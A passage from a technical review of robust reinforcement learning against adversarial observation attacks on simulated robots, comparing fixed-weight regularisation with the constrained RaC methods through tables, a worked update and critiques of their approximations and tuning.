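| Walker2d | 4,672 / 1,615 | 4,732 / 2,669 | 4,401 / 3,254 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,133 / 749 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 3,843 / 3,436 |
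| Ant | 5,596 / 439 | 5,557 / 1,413 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

(The paper gives the Walker2d score at λ = 0.3 as 2,699 in its main comparison and 2,669 here.)

On HalfCheetah, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 more than quadrupled the worst attacked return and reduced the natural return by 6%. Raising it further to 1 improved the worst attacked return by only 8% and reduced the natural return by another 21%. On Ant, raising λ from 0.3 to 1 was still worthwhile, as it doubled the worst attacked return and reduced the natural return by 10%. No single λ suits all four tasks, and on Hopper the middle value did best on both measures.

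Choosing the weight also means deciding how much natural return to give up. On Walker2d, Li and colleagues reported λ = 0.3 in their main comparison, although the lowest return under attack was nearly 600 points higher with λ = 1. Someone who expected frequent attacks would have chosen a larger λ.

### Turning robustness into a constraint

Andam and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a constraint. The designer states a tolerated loss, for instance 20% of the return, and training maximises the natural return subject to

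natural return − worst-case return ≤ tolerance × |natural return|

They call the approach robustness as a constraint (RaC). It uses Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. After each round,

new λ = old λ + step size × (estimated gap − tolerated gap)

and λ never falls below zero. If the policy loses too much under attack, the penalty becomes stronger. If the policy is more robust than necessary, the penalty weakens and training can concentrate on reward. Ordinary regularised training corresponds to a step size of zero.

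RaC-SA estimates the gap with the smoothness bound, and RaC-Radial with the RADIAL bound. A third version, RaC-Mono, replaces the tolerance with a requirement that the worst-case return not fall from one round to the next, which it checks with the bound on improvement. RaC-Mono also uses the worst-case advantage where WocaR-PPO uses the worst-case value, so it avoids adding a large number that is the same for every action in a state.

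### One update in numbers

Suppose RaC-SA is training a policy on Hopper with γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 20%. If the current policy has a discounted return of 250, the tolerated gap is 50.

The program runs the policy and uses convex relaxation to bound how much a false observation could change the action distribution in each recorded state. If the bound on the KL divergence averages 0.02, Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance to 0.1. The largest reward in the recorded data is 4, so the constant K is 2 × 4/0.01², or 80,000. The estimated gap is 80,000 × 0.1, or 8,000.

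With λ's step size at 0.00001, the smallest they tried, λ rises by 0.00001 × (8,000 − 50), or about 0.08. The policy update meanwhile follows the direction

gradient of return − λ × β × gradient of estimated gap

where β rescales the gap's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient. At λ = 0.1, the penalty therefore pushes on the weights a tenth as hard as the return does. λ itself stays fixed while the program adjusts the policy on small groups of samples.

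An estimated gap of 8,000 is absurd for a policy whose whole return is 250, and it has consequences for λ. To satisfy the constraint, the average distance would have to fall to 50/80,000, or 0.0006. With a spread of 0.2, a false observation could then move a single mean torque by no more than 0.00025. More generally, the return can't exceed M/(1 − γ), so the constraint requires an average distance of at most

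tolerance × (1 − γ)/2

This is 0.001 at a tolerance of 20% and 0.0025 at 50%. For comparison, the certified KL divergence of 0.123 for SA-PPO on Hopper corresponds to a limit of about 0.25.

If the program follows the published description, λ should therefore rise in nearly every round until it reaches its cap, which Andam and colleagues chose from 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At the rate in this example, λ would reach a cap of 1 in 13 rounds. RaC-SA would then train with a fixed weight, so the search over caps would be a search over weights. The same applies to RaC-Radial, whose bound is looser still. For RaC-Mono, the estimated improvement is negative for any current policy that reacts to false observations at all, even though leaving the policy unchanged would not change its worst-case return. A plot of λ during training would show whether it adapts.

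### Approximations that forfeit the guarantee

If the constraint held exactly, it would guarantee that no attack within the budget could reduce the return by more than the tolerated share. Two of the substitutions, convex relaxation and Pinsker's inequality, preserve this guarantee because they can only increase the estimated gap.

The program takes the largest reward and advantage from the recorded data, but the proofs need the maximum over all states and actions, including states that the robot reaches only under attack. The program also drops the terms for the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, because keeping them would make the updates too cautious. Andam and colleagues calculate that, for RaC-SA, dropping these terms means the gap may exceed the tolerated gap by 2K times the distance between the two policies. In their example, with K = 80,000 and a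 distance of 0.1, the excess is 16,000. PPO's clip does not enforce a limit on this distance.

Rescaling the gradients removes almost all of the theory's influence on the policy update. For RaC-SA, the estimated gap is K times a distance, so K changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Rescaling by β then cancels this change, so K affects only how fast λ rises. This would explain why training remained stable with a constant that other researchers had avoided as too large, a result Andam and colleagues present as notable. For RaC-Radial, K's counterpart L still sets the balance between the two terms, and it limits the advantage term to at most about 1% of the estimated gap. RaC-Radial may therefore be closer to a smoothness penalty than its name suggests.

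### Results of the constrained methods

Each constrained method is shown with the fixed-weight version that has the same terms:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness, fixed λ | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL + smoothness, fixed λ | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
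| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR value term + smoothness, fixed λ | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Constrained methods have the highest return under the worst attack on every task: RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on the other two. RaC-SA's gain on Walker2d is the most impressive result, and its natural return there is only 6% lower.

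In other cases, the RaC variants did no better than the fixed weight, or did worse. On Hopper, RaC-SA was no better under attack, and its natural return was 36% lower. RaC-Radial scored 886 points lower under attack than the fixed-weight combination on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono scored about 2,840 lower on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues list a gain of 1,418 for RaC-Mono on Walker2d, but they compare it with the WocaR value term alone, although RaC-Mono also contains a smoothness term. They suggest that requiring the worst case to improve steadily may not be enough to produce robust policies.

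They also varied the tolerance and tested the resulting policies with robust Sarsa:

| Task | Method | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| | RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| | RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| | RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

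Stricter tolerances did not always produce more robust policies, although they should if the tolerance worked as intended. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial fell to 888 at the strictest setting, while RaC-SA did best at the loosest. The 50% setting was the worst in four of the six rows, which may be a real effect, but a result at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. Andam and colleagues recommend 20% as the most consistent choice.

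The tolerance also does not predict how much return is lost. The main results appear to use the best tolerance for each task, since the highest score in each row matches the robust Sarsa score in the main comparison. RaC-SA lost 4% of its return on HalfCheetah with a tolerance of 50%, 53% on Hopper with 20%, and 33% on Walker2d with 10%. These are undiscounted episode returns, while the constraint applies to discounted ones, but that difference is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

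The comparison with fixed weights is also uneven. The search covered four values of λ for the smoothness penalty, but up to 48 combinations for RaC-SA (four step sizes for λ, four caps and three tolerances). Picking the best of a larger set tends to give a higher score even if the methods are equally good. The methods also differ in more than λ, because RaC applies the full perturbation budget from the start, whereas the fixed-weight methods raise it gradually.

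The extra computation per run is modest:

| Terms | Fixed λ: hours | Constrained: hours |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 2.19 | 2.50 |
| RADIAL + smoothness | 2.53 | 3.01 |
| WocaR value term + smoothness | 2.76 | 3.21 |

Most of the added time goes into calculating β. In Li and colleagues' test, BARPO took about two hours on the three smaller tasks and nine on Ant, roughly twice as long as plain PPO. Searching for settings adds far more time than any of these differences. With one choice of learning rates and three seeds per setting, trying four fixed weights for the smoothness penalty takes about 26 hours, while trying all 48 combinations for RaC-SA would take 360 hours.
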